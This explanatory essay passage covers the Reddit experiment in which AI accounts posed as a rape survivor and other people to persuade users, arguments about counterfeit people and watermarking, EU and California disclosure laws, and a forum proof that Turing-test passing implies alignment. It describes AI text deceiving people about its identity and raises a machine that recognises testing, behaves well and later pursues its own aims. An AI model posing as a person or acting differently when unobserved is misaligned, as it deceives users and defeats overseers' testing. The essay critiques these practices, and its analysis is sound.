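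The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some presented the writer as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had started the discussion from their posting history. Its instructions falsely stated that these users had given informed consent. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

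In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments. This comparison is weak because they hadn't randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. Also, every AI comment was an attempt to persuade, whereas some ordinary users' comments are jokes or brief questions.

The draft also stated that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This finding is more relevant to trust, because these people had no reason to expect a test. But their silence doesn't prove that they believed the accounts were human. The forum's rules forbid members to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith, so anyone with doubts had a reason to keep quiet, and most forum readers never comment.

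The main ethical objection was that nobody had consented. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers replied that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know what such accounts could do. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

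The researchers were right that a disclosed experiment would have measured something else, but their check for harm was too narrow because it covered each comment separately. A comment from an invented rape survivor may be polite and reasonable, but once members learn that the survivor was invented, they have reason to doubt the next real survivor who writes there, even if that person took no part in the original conversation.

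### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known argument against such accounts in a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. He compared machines that pose as people to forged banknotes, which cheat those who accept them and, in large enough numbers, make people refuse genuine notes. Dennett thought such machines would similarly make people distrust conversation with real people. He argued that democracy depends on citizens informing themselves by listening to one another, which they can't do if they never know whether they are listening to a person. He called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted the law to punish both making them and passing them on, as it does with counterfeit money. He also suggested a technical safeguard modelled on the pattern on banknotes that stops photocopiers from copying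 them.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022), in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, had drawn a similar conclusion from a medieval legend. In the legend, the prophet Jeremiah builds a golem, an artificial man who can speak. The golem warns that people will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made those they meet in the street, and advises Jeremiah to unmake him.

Their own, milder remedy was for a model to hide a regular pattern of letters in its text, such as an "o" every 64 characters, which a reader could find with a little effort. This might work for an essay, but a chat message shorter than 64 characters can't contain two of these marks, and adding a word between two marks breaks the spacing. The pattern would do little to protect people in conversations like those in the Turing tests, where messages, including the persona's, were short.

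A ban on making human-like machines would also prohibit useful ones. Medical students practise on actors who play patients, and a model can play a patient whenever and as often as a student likes. Hasan and colleagues trained their models for this kind of role. A simulated patient who answered every question in neat paragraphs would poorly prepare students to talk to a frightened person who forgets things. Wang and colleagues' simulated users are another example of useful human-like machines.

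These uses don't refute Dennett's argument against passing machines off as people. A medical student knows that the patient is simulated, just as a film crew knows that its prop money is fake. The harm comes when either is passed off as real. But a model trained to play a convincing patient can also play one on a support forum, and its developers can't control this once they have released it. That is a good reason to restrict access to the most convincing models and to mark their text where possible, but a weaker reason to ban such training.

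Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that people respond emotionally to a machine even when they know it is one, a problem that neither a ban on deception nor a watermark would solve. They describe a man named Joshua who talked to a chatbot built to imitate his dead girlfriend. He knew she had died, and told the chatbot so, but the conversations still affected him deeply.

### Duties to disclose

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure over a ban. These four duties bear most directly on human-like text:

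| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Companies must design chatbots and agents so that people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| California's bot law | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote | 1 July 2019 |
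| California's companion chatbot law | Operators must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could think it human | 1 January 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act, set the later date for marking older systems. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* (2026), this was the only extension it made under Article 50. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, which caused some confusion about whether it had delayed the whole Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the duty to identify chatbots took effect on time. The marking duty has covered older systems since 2 December 2026.

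Companies don't have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that the European Commission reads this exception narrowly, because people may know that chatbots exist without recognising one when they meet it. Jones and Bergen's results support this view, since their interrogators knew that one of two witnesses was a machine and still often chose the wrong one. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions isn't enough disclosure, and an AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but breaking the law itself can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

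Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) gives the example of an automated telephone line, which must say that it is automated at the start of a call and repeat this during a long one. Under California's companion chatbot law, if an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

These laws protect the customers of honest companies better than they protect trust in strangers. California's bot law wouldn't obviously cover an experiment like the one on Reddit, because the accounts weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election. The EU rules reach further, but they still let people present AI text as their own in some cases. The duty to identify a chatbot doesn't apply to a tool that helps a human representative write a reply. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency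 rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* (2026) reports that a separate duty to label AI text on matters of public interest covers only text without human review or editorial control. Somebody who runs fifty false accounts and approves each comment might argue that both exceptions apply, and is unlikely to label the comments anyway.

Even when disclosure works, people learn what they are talking to but not whether the answers are right. In the experiment that Hedrih reported, labelling political messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

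### Whether passing could make a machine trustworthy

Some people have hoped that a demanding enough Turing test could show that an AI is safe. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) describes a machine as behaviourally aligned if its behaviour can't be distinguished from a human's. Moral behaviour is part of human behaviour, so giving a machine human values becomes a special case of making it behave like a person.

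A forum post, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, tries to turn this idea into a proof. It assumes a much stronger test than any that researchers have run. For every person, there must be a machine copy that no detector can tell from the original by its outputs, even with a year of behaviour to compare and 10³⁰ computing operations to do it with. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Replace one powerful person, such as the president of the United States, with their copy.
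2. If the world then turns out detectably different, the rest of the world has acted as a detector and the copy has failed the test.
3. The copy passes by assumption, so the world must turn out the same.
4. Repeat this for everyone else who has any control over the world.
5. AI now runs the world, with the same results as if people had gone on running it.

The post defines an AI as aligned if it produces those results, so the conclusion follows if every step holds. Step 4 is the weak one, because differences too small to detect can add up. If each replacement changes the probability of a disaster by at most *ε*, then *n* replacements can change it by up to *nε*. Suppose the detector misses any change smaller than one in 10,000. After 10,000 replacements, *nε* is 1, and the argument no longer rules out anything.

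Using the rest of the world as the detector also appears to break the limit on operations. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common rough estimate, eight billion people would perform about 2.5 × 10³² in a year, some 250 times the limit. The post suggests that a much smaller detector would probably do, but the proof does not establish this.

Commenters concentrated on another objection, that a clever machine might realise it was being tested, behave like a person until the test ended, and then pursue its own aims. The post's author answered that such a machine would have failed, because the strong test covers how it behaves in all circumstances, including when nobody is watching. One commenter compared this to a bank that tests applicants for honesty and hires one who passes, who then steals all its money. It would be odd for the bank to conclude that the thief had failed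 the test, since the test was meant to detect dishonesty before the bank hired anyone.

Another commenter said that the argument now amounted to "aligned AI = aligned AI". That is slightly unfair because, as the author pointed out, a person might also betray you given the chance, and the copy only has to be equally likely to do so. The strong test is therefore a meaningful standard, but nobody can establish that a machine meets it before trusting the machine with something important.

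Ordinary testing gives more limited assurance. If a machine behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, so 1,000 trials without a failure suggest a rate below 0.3 per cent. But this estimate holds only for situations like those tested. If the machine can tell when it is handling real money, 1,000 successful trials with pretend money give no upper limit on how often it would steal real money.

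The author's best reply is that developers could look for the smallest model that imitates a given person, because a small model would have no room for a hidden agenda. Such a model might help if someone managed to build it, but the models that pass Turing tests today are almost the opposite. GPT-4.5 was a large general-purpose model playing a persona, and its success in that role does not show what it would do under different instructions.

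Even a perfect copy would be only as trustworthy as the original. Another commenter noted that human organisations already produce dictatorship, corruption and wars of aggression. The author accepted that much would depend on how the copies were organised, and thought it would be a considerable success if the outcome were no worse than the one people would reach by themselves.
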